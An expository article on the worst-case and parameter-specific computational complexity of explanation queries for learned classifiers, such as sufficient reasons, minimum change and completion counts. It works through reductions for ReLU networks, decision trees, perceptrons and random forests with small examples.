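# Worst-case and parameter-specific complexity of explaining learned classifiers

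## Explanation queries and how their difficulty is measured

Formal explainability is a branch of machine learning research that gives precise mathematical definitions of explanations for a model's decisions and looks for methods that provably meet them. The many heuristic methods select or score input features without this guarantee. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) point out in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* that a heuristic explanation of one decision can also fit another input that the model classifies differently. Much of the field consists of theorems about how much computation the guarantees require.

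Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did some of the earliest work on how hard it is to compute explanations of a model's decisions. They imagine a journal whose editor leaves the decisions to a machine-learning system. An author asks why it rejected a paper. The editor could reply that the system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, or that it rejects any paper longer than 10 pages in a font below 11 points, whatever the content. These replies answer different questions about the same model and the same input. An explanation query is a question of this kind, stated precisely enough for a program to answer it.

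### Models and model classes

Barceló and colleagues define a model as a Boolean function that takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Real classifiers also take ages and pixel values, but restricting features to 0 and 1 keeps the definitions short. Most of what follows uses a model that accepts if at least two of its three features are 1. The input to explain is (1,1,1), which the model accepts.

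Several kinds of model can compute this function. A perceptron is a linear model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and accepts if the total is zero or more. With weights 1, 1, 1 and bias −2, it computes this function. A decision tree can test the first feature, then the second, and look at the third only if the first two disagree. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote, and three trees with one test each are enough for this function. A ReLU network stacks layers of weighted sums and replaces every negative sum in the inner layers with 0; with no inner layers, it is a perceptron.

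A model's trained parameters are the weights, thresholds and splits that training sets. A model class is the set of all models of one form, whatever their trained parameters. For example, perceptrons with any number of features and any rational weights form one class, and the perceptron with weights 1, 1, 1 and bias −2 is one member.

### The queries

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in the given input determine the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set S suffices for an input x if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z. Each way of filling in the features outside S is called a completion. The sufficiency check is the problem of deciding whether a given set S suffices for x. For the input (1,1,1), the first two features suffice because the model accepts both completions, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). By symmetry, any two features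 suffice. The first feature alone does not, because the model rejects the completion (1,0,0).

When inputs have a fixed number of features, a sufficient reason always exists, because the full set of feature values determines the classifier's output. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sufficient reason may not exist for graphs and strings, where one complete input can be contained in another. For example, "great" is a positive review and "not great" is a negative one, so even the full text of the first does not guarantee a positive label, because the second contains it too. Most complexity results concern inputs of fixed length, where this cannot happen.

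The whole input is a useless explanation, so people look for sufficient reasons that are small in one of two senses. A sufficient reason is minimum if no other has fewer features, and subset-minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that every minimum reason is subset-minimal but not the other way round. Under the two-of-three rule, the two notions coincide for (1,1,1), because all its subset-minimal reasons have two features. They differ under the rule "accept if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 and 3 both are". For (1,1,1), feature 1 alone is then a minimum reason, while features 2 and 3 together form a subset-minimal reason twice the size.

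The gap matters because a simple procedure always finds a subset-minimal reason but not always a minimum one. It starts with all the features, goes through them one at a time, and discards a feature whenever the rest still suffice. This takes one sufficiency check per feature. On the two-of-three model, it discards feature 1 and keeps 2 and 3, which form a minimum reason. On the altered rule, the same order ends at the same pair and misses the smaller reason. A different order would have found it, but the procedure includes no way to choose the order.

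Terminology varies between papers. Many authors call a subset-minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that need not be minimal, whereas *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) calls any such set an "abductive explanation". Comparing theorems across papers therefore requires checking their definitions first.

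The minimum change is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the output. Flipping one feature of (1,1,1) leaves two 1s and the model still accepts, but flipping two makes it reject, so the minimum change is 2. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) connects this query with counterfactual explanations, which tell a refused applicant, for example, what would have led to acceptance. The query is also related to sufficiency, because a set of features is sufficient exactly when changing only the other features can never change the output.

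The completion count is the number of ways to fill in the unfixed features that give a positive output. If the first feature is fixed to 1 and the other two are left open, the model rejects (1,0,0) and accepts the other three completions, so the count is 3. If the open features were independent fair coin flips, the chance of acceptance would be 3/4. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) instead defines the count as the proportion of completions that keep the original prediction. For an accepted input, the two versions give the same information, and a proportion of 1 means that the fixed features are enough to determine the prediction.

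Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give every feature a score instead of selecting a set of features. To define them, we reveal the input's features one at a time in some order and, at each step, average the model's output over the features still hidden. A feature's Shapley value is how much this average changes when the feature is revealed, averaged over all orders.

### Complexity classes

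Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. It deals mostly with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer, so researchers restate "find the minimum change" as "is there a change of at most k features?" and make k part of the input. This changes the difficulty little, since asking the question with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes gives the minimum number of features.

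The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's running time at size n as the maximum number of steps it takes on any input of that size, which is why results that use this measure are called worst-case. The input to an explanation query includes both the instance to explain and the model with all its trained parameters, so the maximum is taken over models as well as instances.

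**Polynomial time (P).** A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in fewer steps than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Checking sufficiency on a decision tree is an example. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree, follows the matching branch at each test on a fixed feature, and follows both branches at each test on a free feature. The set of fixed features suffices if every leaf it reaches has the same label. In the two-of-three tree, fixing the first two features to 1 leads to a single accepting leaf, so those two features suffice. The work is at most proportional to the size of the tree, whereas trying every completion with 100 free features would take about 10³⁰ runs of the model. Theorists treat problems in P as feasible, but this is a rough convention, since P also includes problems that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

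**NP** is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Minimum change on a ReLU network is one of these problems. Suppose the question is whether altering at most two features of (1,1,1) can change the output. The input (0,0,1) proves that it can, and we can check this by counting the features that differ, running the model on both inputs and comparing the outputs. Finding such an input may still take a long search.

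**coNP** is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The sufficiency check on a ReLU network is in this class because a single completion with a different output, like (1,0,0) for the first feature alone, proves that a set does not suffice. When a set does suffice, nobody knows of an equally short proof that works for all networks.

**The second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ)** is the class of problems that ask whether there is something that meets a condition in all cases. One such problem is whether an input has a sufficient reason with at most k features, which is a set of at most k features that keeps the output the same for all completions. For (1,1,1), the answer is no at k = 1 and yes at k = 2. On a network, this question is harder than an NP question because checking a proposed set, such as the first two features, is itself a coNP problem. On decision trees,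 the check is fast, so the proposed set is already a short proof and the query is in NP.

A problem is in **DP** if its answer is "yes" exactly when the answers to an NP problem and a coNP problem are both "yes". An example from Izza and Marques-Silva is deciding whether a given set of features is a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a random forest's decision. In the running example, checking that features 1 and 2 suffice is the coNP part, and checking that neither can be dropped is the NP part. Neither can be dropped because the classifier rejects (0,1,0), so feature 2 alone does not suffice, and rejects (1,0,0), so feature 1 alone does not.

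**#P** (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version of NP. A #P problem is to count how many short proofs there are. Deciding whether the classifier accepts any completion with the first feature fixed to 1 is an NP problem, and counting how many of them it accepts, which is 3 here, is a #P problem. A computer that could get the answer to any #P problem in a single step could solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and in all the levels above it, in polynomial time.

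### Reductions and completeness

Membership in one of these classes puts an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. Showing that the problem is difficult requires a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that converts every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member.

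As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Cook and Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Because reductions can be chained, later authors could prove another NP problem complete by reducing a known complete problem to it.

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof for random forests starts from formulas that consist of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of conditions, and the formula is true when at least one alternative holds. Deciding whether a given set of conditions forces such a formula to be true, and no longer does if any condition is dropped, is DP-complete. Given a formula with n alternatives, they build one tree per alternative, which votes yes exactly when that alternative holds, and add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. A majority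 of the 2n − 1 trees is n, so the forest accepts exactly when at least one alternative holds, and it therefore computes the formula. For example, the two-of-three rule has three alternatives (features 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3), which makes five trees. On (1,1,0) one alternative holds, so its tree and the two constant trees vote yes and the forest accepts. On (1,0,0) only the two constant trees vote yes, so the forest rejects. A fast method for recognising subset-minimal reasons for every random forest would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly.

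Any logical formula can be translated into a ReLU network gate by gate. Barceló and colleagues observe that relu(1 − x) computes NOT and relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) computes AND, where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. A fast sufficiency check for all networks would therefore give a fast way to test whether a formula is always true. One could build the formula's network, confirm that it accepts some input, and check whether the empty set of features suffices for that input. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the sufficiency check is coNP-complete, minimum change is NP-complete, the minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the completion count is #P-complete.

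An NP-completeness result shows that no algorithm is both correct and fast on every instance, provided that P differs from NP. Almost all theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, and if they were equal, minimum change on networks would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The result also does not identify which instances are slow. The difficult forests and networks in the reductions above were translated from difficult formulas, not trained on data.

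These theorems are all about classes of models. Barceló and colleagues write Q(C) for a query Q restricted to the models in a class C, and call one class of models more "c-interpretable" than another for a query if the query falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. But a bank that has trained a network and owes an applicant a reason wants to know how much computation it will take to explain the decisions of that one network, whose parameters are fixed. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their framework, and suggest looking for the quantities that determine how hard a class is to interpret in practice. Parameterized complexity, which treats a number such as a network's depth separately from input size, is one attempt at that. The central question for the rest of the subject is how much the bank can learn about its own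 network from a theorem about all ReLU networks, and which other measure of difficulty might be more informative.

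## Why a single trained model has no complexity class

The sufficiency check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but this does not imply that explaining the decisions of one trained ReLU network, such as a bank's, must take a long time. The theorem describes how running time grows with network size across an infinite family of networks, and the bank's network has a fixed size.

### What each statement takes the maximum over

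Suppose an algorithm A decides whether a set S of features suffices for an input x of a model M, and write time(A, M, x, S) for the number of steps it takes. The worst-case running time of A on a class C is a function of the size n:

T(n) = the maximum of time(A, M, x, S) over all models M in C, inputs x and sets S of total size n.

A parameter-specific analysis holds the model fixed and takes the maximum over what is left:

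T(M) = the maximum of time(A, M, x, S) over all inputs x and sets S for this M.

A complexity class describes how T(n) grows with n, so it can apply to the problem but not to a single trained model M, because T(M) is one number, however large.

If P differs from NP, coNP-completeness implies that for every correct algorithm and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many sizes n with a network, an input and a set of total size n on which the algorithm takes more than p(n) steps. With the quantifiers in this order, the network can depend on the algorithm, so two algorithms may be slow on entirely different networks. The result therefore doesn't imply what the bank fears, which is that every algorithm is slow on the bank's own network.

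### A table answers every query about one model

No single trained network is hard to explain in the asymptotic sense. In a sufficiency check, each feature is fixed to 0, fixed to 1 or left free, so a model with n features allows 3ⁿ different checks. All the answers could be computed once and stored in a table, and every later check would be a lookup.

For the two-of-three model, the table has 27 entries. Seven are "always accepts" (at least two features fixed to 1), seven are "always rejects" (at least two fixed to 0), and the other 13 are "depends on the free features". The table can also be filled in mechanically, by running the model for each entry with no free feature and computing every other entry from two entries, one with a free feature set to 0 and one with that feature set to 1. With 11 features, the table has 177,147 entries and takes 2,048 runs of the model and 175,099 combinations,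 which a laptop can do easily. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and its table would have about 10³⁷⁴ entries, too many to store.

Complexity theory does not distinguish between these two cases. For one model, n is a constant, so 3ⁿ is too, and looking up an entry in a table of that size takes constant time. The same holds for the other queries, since a table of minimum changes or of minimum sufficient reasons needs one entry for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and a table of completion counts needs 3ⁿ numbers. The table is not even necessary, because trying all completions takes at most 2⁷⁸⁴ runs of the image model, which is also a constant. Assigning a complexity class to a single network is therefore correct but useless, because every trained network gets the same lowest class.

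Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011) find the same loophole when comparing logical languages in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*. They want translations between languages to be easy to compute, but they observe that a lookup table would translate any one fixed set of formulas in constant time. Since the table would be exponentially large, they rule it out by limiting the size of the translating circuit. Limiting size as well as time also makes it possible to ask a sensible question about fixed models.

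### Upper bounds carry over to one model, lower bounds do not

An upper bound for a class of models holds for each model in the class. The sufficiency check on a decision tree visits each node at most once, so on a trained tree with 1,000 nodes it makes at most 1,000 visits, regardless of the training data.

Barceló and colleagues find minimum sufficient reasons for perceptrons by ranking features. For an accepted input, the algorithm computes how much flipping each feature would lower the total, keeps the k features with the largest drops, and tests whether they suffice. Take weights 5, 2, 2, 1, a bias of −6 and an input of four 1s. If only the first feature is kept, the total can fall to 5 − 6 = −1, and the perceptron rejects. If the first two are kept, the lowest possible total is 7 − 6 = 1, so they suffice. No single feature suffices, because the first has the largest drop and it failed.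 The algorithm works for every perceptron the bank could train.

The algorithm and its step count carry over to a single trained model, but the label "P" does not. Membership in P alone doesn't specify the exponent or the constant factor, so it puts no limit on the number of steps for one model of one size.

A lower bound for a class of models does not show that any particular model in it is hard to explain. The sufficiency check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but that class includes networks whose weights are all 0. Their output never changes, so the empty set is sufficient for every input. An upper bound for a class also holds for its subclasses, while a lower bound also holds for any class that contains it. Barceló and colleagues use this when they prove that finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees, and therefore also for free binary decision diagrams, a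 larger class in which branches may merge. A single trained model is the smallest possible subclass, so the upper bounds for its class carry over to it but the lower bounds do not.

### Fixing the question is different from fixing the model

Some papers on explanation queries use data complexity, a notion that goes back to Moshe Vardi's work on databases. It holds the query fixed and treats only the data as input, and a reader could easily mistake the fixed query for a fixed model. Data complexity suits a company that writes a query once and runs it for years on a growing database.

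Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, apply the measure to explanations, writing each kind as a formula in a logical language. The formula stays fixed, and the input is the model and the instance to explain. The trained parameters are therefore still part of the input, and the maximum is still taken over the whole class.

Their results show how hard explanation can remain when only the question is fixed. They first study an older language called FOIL, whose formulas can refer to which inputs the model accepts and which partial inputs extend which others. They prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, FOIL has a formula whose evaluation on decision trees is hard for that level. They then design a more restricted language, Explainer, in which each fixed query can be answered with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver (a program that decides satisfiability).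 This holds for every class of models in which a fast algorithm can check whether a model accepts all completions of a partial input, and whether it rejects them all. In both theorems the model still varies, and if it is fixed too, the table argument applies again.

The opposite choice would be to fix the model and let the formula grow. Formulas can be arbitrarily long, so there would be infinitely many questions about a single model, and no finite table could hold all the answers. The bank does not have this problem, because its applicants ask a few kinds of question about many different inputs.

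### One fixed network for each input size

One can study growth with fixed weights by taking a sequence of networks, one for each input size, and examining how the computation needed to answer a query grows along the sequence. Complexity theorists call this setting non-uniform because an algorithm may use different prepared information at each size.

An advice function assigns a string to every input size. An algorithm with advice is given the string for the size of its input, even if no program could compute that string. P/poly is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The advice can depend only on the input's size because, as Cadoli and colleagues point out, it could otherwise simply be the answer, and its length must be limited because it could otherwise be a table of the answers for every input of that size.

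For a sequence of networks, the advice can be any information about the network of that size, such as its weights or an equivalent circuit that is easier to query. The bank can prepare this information in advance because it knows its network long before the next applicant arrives. Liberatore and Schaerf, in *Compilability of Abduction*, describe the same situation in diagnosis. A mechanic knows in advance that a flat battery stops a car from starting, and learns only later that a particular car will not start, so a program can process the general knowledge before a fault is reported. Liberatore and Schaerf limit the size of the preprocessing's output but not its running time, since even an exponentially long computation can have a short result.

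Queries can still be hard when the weights are fixed. The coNP-hardness proof for ReLU networks encodes the formula in the weights, so every formula becomes a different network, and the query is always about the empty set. Fixing the weights rules out this encoding, but the formula can be encoded in the input instead.

### A network whose weights are fixed and whose queries are hard

The construction starts from m variables v₁ to vₘ, each 0 or 1. A literal is either a variable vᵢ or its negation, which has the value 1 − vᵢ. A 3-literal clause joins three literals on different variables with "or", as in "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃", and is false only when all three literals are 0. Each choice of three variables gives 8 possible clauses, because each variable can appear plain or negated. A formula is a set of these clauses, and it is true when all of them are true. Deciding whether some assignment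 of the variables makes a formula true is NP-complete, even for formulas of this kind.

The network has two kinds of input: the m variables, and one selector s_c for each possible clause c. Setting s_c to 1 means that the clause belongs to the formula. For each clause with literals l₁, l₂ and l₃ there is one hidden unit,

relu(s_c − l₁ − l₂ − l₃).

The unit outputs 1 if the clause is selected and all its literals are 0. Otherwise, the quantity in brackets is zero or less and the unit outputs 0. Each unit therefore detects whether its clause is selected and the assignment violates it. The output neuron has no bias and gives every hidden unit a weight of −1. It outputs 1 when its weighted total is zero or more, so the network outputs 1 if the hidden units add up to 0, and 0 otherwise.

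The network therefore accepts if and only if the variables satisfy every selected clause. Its weights depend only on m. To test a particular formula, we set the selectors to match it and choose variable values that violate one of its clauses, which is easy to do by making that clause's three literals 0. The network then outputs 0. We ask whether the selectors alone suffice for that output. They do exactly when every assignment to the variables violates some selected clause, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable.

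With m = 3 there are 8 clauses, so the network has 11 inputs and 8 hidden units. Each of the eight assignments violates exactly one clause:

| v₁, v₂, v₃ | The clause it violates | Hidden unit for that clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | v₁ or v₂ or v₃ | relu(s − v₁ − v₂ − v₃) |
| 0, 0, 1 | v₁ or v₂ or not v₃ | relu(s − v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − 1) |
| 0, 1, 0 | v₁ or not v₂ or v₃ | relu(s − v₁ + v₂ − v₃ − 1) |
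| 0, 1, 1 | v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃ | relu(s − v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 2) |
| 1, 0, 0 | not v₁ or v₂ or v₃ | relu(s + v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − 1) |
| 1, 0, 1 | not v₁ or v₂ or not v₃ | relu(s + v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − 2) |
| 1, 1, 0 | not v₁ or not v₂ or v₃ | relu(s + v₁ + v₂ − v₃ − 2) |
| 1, 1, 1 | not v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃ | relu(s + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 3) |

If all eight selectors are 1, exactly one hidden unit outputs 1 whatever values the variables take. The sum is then 1 and the network outputs 0, so the selectors suffice. They no longer suffice if the selector for "v₁ or v₂ or v₃" is 0, the other seven are 1, and the input to be explained has all three variables at 1. For that input, the last unit in the table outputs 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, so the network still outputs 0. But if the variables change to 0, 0, 0, the only clause they violate is not selected, so all the units output 0 and the network outputs 1.

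Cadoli and colleagues use the same device to prove that certain logical theories are hard to query, however much they are preprocessed. They list all 3-literal clauses over n variables, add one new variable for each clause, and build a theory that depends only on n. The query specifies which clauses the formula contains. Another of their proofs, about logic programs, uses a hard graph problem and a fixed program with a variable for every possible edge.

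### Why preprocessing the network would not help

Suppose someone could spend unlimited time studying each network in this sequence and write a polynomial-length summary that let a polynomial-time program answer every sufficiency check on that network. Such a program could also use the summaries to decide the satisfiability of every formula made of 3-literal clauses, so all of NP would be in P/poly. By a theorem of Karp and Lipton (1980), which Cadoli and colleagues cite, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, so the higher levels would contain no additional problems.

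The proof, in outline, starts from the fact that a program that decides satisfiability can also find a satisfying assignment. It sets v₁ to 1, checks whether the formula is still satisfiable, switches v₁ to 0 if not, and moves on to v₂. If short summaries exist, we can therefore replace the question "for every u, is there a v that satisfies a given condition together with u?" with "is there a summary that, for every u, produces a v satisfying the condition?" A faulty summary cannot lead to a false yes, because we test every v it produces. The new question has the form "there is … for every", which defines Σ₂ᵖ. Repeating the swap reduces any longer chain of alternating quantifiers to two.

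Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. Assuming that the hierarchy does not collapse this way is also stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses, but it might collapse to its second level even if P ≠ NP.

*Preprocessing of intractable problems* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2002) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. It splits each problem into a part known in advance and a part that arrives later, and classifies problems by how hard they remain after any preprocessing with a polynomial-size result. *Monotonic reductions, representative equivalence, and compilation of intractable problems* (Liberatore, 2001) gives sufficient conditions for showing that even exponentially long preprocessing will not make a problem efficiently solvable. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) gives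 the intuition behind such conditions, which is that preprocessing one part of an instance does not reduce difficulty that comes only from the other part. The clause network is an extreme case because all formulas over the same m variables share one network and differ only in the input.

A related result covers models that are themselves formulas. Clause entailment is the problem of deciding whether a given clause is true whenever a fixed formula is true. This is equivalent to checking whether making every literal of the clause false forces the formula to be false, so it is a sufficiency check for the output 0. Bova, de Haan and colleagues (2016), in *Positive and Negative Results for Parameterized Compilability*, credit Selman and Kautz with discovering that no polynomial-size compilation can make this problem easy for all formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second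 level. Bova and colleagues add that compilers whose output is exponentially large in the worst case are nevertheless efficient in practice. One therefore has to try compiling a particular trained model to find out whether it has a small compiled form.

The clause network shows that explanation queries can be hard even when the weights are fixed. But nobody trained this network, and the result describes growth with m, so it does not establish how hard any individual network is to explain. In the network with m = 3, the selectors suffice for the output 0 only if all eight of them are 1, so checking this requires reading only eight bits. With m = 20, the network has 9,140 inputs and a full table would need about 10⁴³⁶¹ entries. But fixing the selectors leaves only 20 features free, so 1,048,576 runs of the network are enough to check whether the selectors suffice. The theorem does not identify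 the m at which the queries require too much computation.

### Numbers that one model does have

The bank can still measure concrete quantities, such as the number of entries in a table, the number of calls to a solver, and the running time in seconds on a stated machine. For example, the procedure that discards features one at a time makes 784 sufficiency checks on the image model, and each can be timed. These times depend on the program and the machine as well as on the model. A check that finishes in a second was easy, but one that runs for a week isn't necessarily hard, because it may only have been a bad match for that solver.

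Circuit size avoids this dependence. The smallest circuit that decides all of a model's sufficiency checks has a number of gates that depends only on the model. This number is the closest thing to a complexity class that a single network can have, since P/poly is also the class of problems whose circuits grow only polynomially with input size. The drawback is that a lower bound on the number requires a proof that no smaller circuit works, whereas any working circuit gives an upper bound. For the clause network with m = 3, one AND gate with eight inputs is enough to decide whether the selectors suffice for the output 0.

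A single model can also be measured by its description length. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. It defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and its central quantity is the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve. On the two-of-three model, the rule "always accept" is wrong for 4 of the 8 inputs, "accept if feature 1 is 1" is wrong for 2, and only a program that computes the exact rule has zero error.

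Every model has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can compute it in general. It also depends on the programming language. Rao proves that changing the language alters it by at most a constant that is the same for all functions, and notes that this constant is negligible for sufficiently complex ones. This guarantee is again asymptotic, so for two particular models of similar length, the choice of language could decide which counts as simpler.

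More importantly for the bank, a short description does not make queries easy to answer. The clause network for any m has a very short description, consisting of the construction above and the number m, but its sufficiency checks become as hard as unsatisfiability as m grows. A full decision tree on 20 features with random leaf labels takes about a million bits to describe, one for each leaf, but a sufficiency check visits at most 2,097,151 nodes, and the same simple algorithm works for every input.

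## The case for worst-case results over whole model classes

A bank may have to choose between a decision tree, a linear model and a neural network before training any of them, and want to know which will let it explain its decisions. Only results about whole model classes can help with this choice, because there are no trained parameters to analyze or running times to measure yet.

People often claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, but no one could prove or refute this without a precise definition of interpretability. Barceló and colleagues offer c-interpretability as a formal stand-in for the subjective idea.

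### Ranking classes by the cost of a query

Take a query Q and two classes of models, C₁ and C₂. C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable than C₂ with respect to Q if three conditions hold:

- Q(C₁) is in a complexity class K₁.
- Q(C₂) is hard for a complexity class K₂.
- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

A ranking therefore takes two proofs, an upper bound for one class and a reduction showing that the other, C₂, is hard. Failure to find a fast algorithm for C₂ doesn't prove that none exists. Even with a reduction, that conclusion usually depends on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, so the rankings do too.

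Barceló and colleagues apply the definition to perceptrons, ReLU networks and free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may merge but no path tests a feature twice.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Sufficiency check | P | P | coNP-complete |
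| Completion count | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are strictly harder than both other classes in every row except the last, where they are as hard as perceptrons. This agrees with the folklore, but the table does not rank trees against linear models, because perceptrons are easier for minimum sufficient reasons and diagrams are easier for completion counts.

The fast algorithms for diagrams work from the leaves up. To find the minimum change, they give each leaf 0 if its label differs from the current output and infinity otherwise. Each test then gets either the number of the branch the input follows or that of the other branch plus 1 for the flipped feature, whichever is smaller. On the two-of-three tree with input (1,1,1), the root gets 2, which is the minimum change. A similar pass finds the completion count by adding up accepting completions.

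Counting the inputs a perceptron accepts is hard because perceptrons can encode the knapsack problem. The counting version of that problem is to find how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to at most k. A perceptron whose weights are the negatives of these numbers and whose bias is k accepts exactly those subsets. The numbers must be large for this to be hard, since counting is fast for perceptrons with small whole-number weights. Barceló and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for any perceptron as closely as desired, but that no such algorithm exists for networks under standard assumptions.

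Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a directed graph without cycles has k vertices that dominate the rest, meaning that every other vertex has an incoming edge from one of the k. Barceló and colleagues number the vertices so that edges run from lower to higher numbers, and build a tree with one feature per vertex. The tree tests the features from the highest number down until one is 0, then accepts if at least one vertex with an edge into that feature's vertex has the value 1. It also accepts if no feature is 0.

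For the all-ones input, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the matching vertices dominate the graph. If they do, the first 0 the tree reads belongs to a vertex outside the set. Some vertex in the set has an edge into that vertex, so the tree accepts. If they miss a vertex, we can set that vertex and every vertex with an edge into it to 0 and all other features to 1, and the tree rejects. Finding the smallest sufficient reason therefore means finding the smallest dominating set, which is NP-hard.

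### How the weights of a network encode a hard problem

For networks, the proofs use the gates from the first section, relu(1 − x) for NOT and relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) for AND. An OR gate negates its inputs, applies AND and negates the result. Each layer feeds only the next, so Barceló and colleagues add units that compute relu(x), which carry a 0 or 1 forward unchanged to the layer where it is used. A polynomial-time procedure can then turn any Boolean circuit into a network that computes the same function.

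Their proof that minimum change is NP-complete starts from vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete. The network has one input y_v for each vertex v, which is 1 when v belongs to the chosen set. An edge between u and v is uncovered when y_u and y_v are both 0. This is the AND of two NOTs, relu((1 − y_u) + (1 − y_v) − 1), which simplifies to one hidden unit per edge:

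relu(1 − y_u − y_v).

The output neuron gives every hidden unit the weight −1 and has no bias. Its total is minus the number of uncovered edges, so the network accepts exactly when the chosen vertices cover the graph. (Barceló and colleagues translate the formula gate by gate. Merging the gates as above gives an equivalent network with a single hidden layer.)

The input to explain is all zeros, which represents choosing no vertices. If the graph has any edge, the network rejects this input, and changing the output requires flipping features whose vertices together cover every edge. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

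In a cycle of five vertices, the edges are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1, so the network has five inputs and five hidden units.

| Features flipped to 1 | Uncovered edges | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all five | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 4–5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | none | 0 | 1 |

Each vertex touches two edges, so two vertices cover at most four of the five. Two flips are therefore not enough, and the minimum change is 3.

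Only the weights in this construction encode the graph, since the input to explain is always all zeros. This is the reverse of the clause network in the previous section. Every weight is 0 or −1, and the networks have only one hidden layer, so limiting the size of the weights or the number of hidden layers to one would not exclude them.

### What a theorem about a class can offer

The results in the table do not depend on a dataset, a training run or a machine, so the complexity of minimum change on decision diagrams is the same now as it was in 2020 and will stay the same. If the bank instead timed queries on fifty trained networks, it would have to repeat the work for each new solver, and the times might not carry over to networks trained on other data.

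An upper bound for a class of models holds for every model in the class. A bank that retrains its decision tree every month therefore knows that minimum changes will be quick to compute on every future tree of reasonable size, which it could not learn by timing the computation on its current tree.

Negative results matter most to people who have to deal with every model in a class. A vendor of explanation software for ReLU networks does not choose which networks customers supply, and if P ≠ NP, no program can find the exact minimum change quickly for every ReLU network. Regulators also have to write one rule for many models. Artelt and colleagues connect their results to the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain algorithmic decisions, and suggest that complexity could affect whether such rules are feasible. They argue that some types of classifier may be unsuitable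 for applications that require exact counterfactuals.

A hardness proof can also apply well beyond the class it was written for. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) prove their theorems for Boolean circuits and observe that they carry over to any type of classifier that can represent such circuits efficiently. This includes ReLU networks with all weights and biases in {−1, 0, 1}, and Bayesian networks, whose probability tables can encode logic gates. To extend all the hardness results to a new architecture, a researcher needs to show only that it can represent circuits with models of similar size.

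The theorems of Wäldchen and colleagues concern a looser version of the sufficient reason. A set of features is δ-relevant if fixing those features and choosing the others at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. They argue that full sufficiency is too strict for images, because changing a small patch can often alter the prediction, so a sufficient reason has to cover most of the picture. Loosening the definition does not make the problem easier. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP. This class contains problems of deciding whether some candidate passes a test, where the test is whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property.

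Approximation does not help much either. The full set of d features is always δ-relevant and is at most d times larger than necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any fixed α between 0 and 1. This holds even for α close to 0, where the guarantee would be barely better than that of returning every feature.

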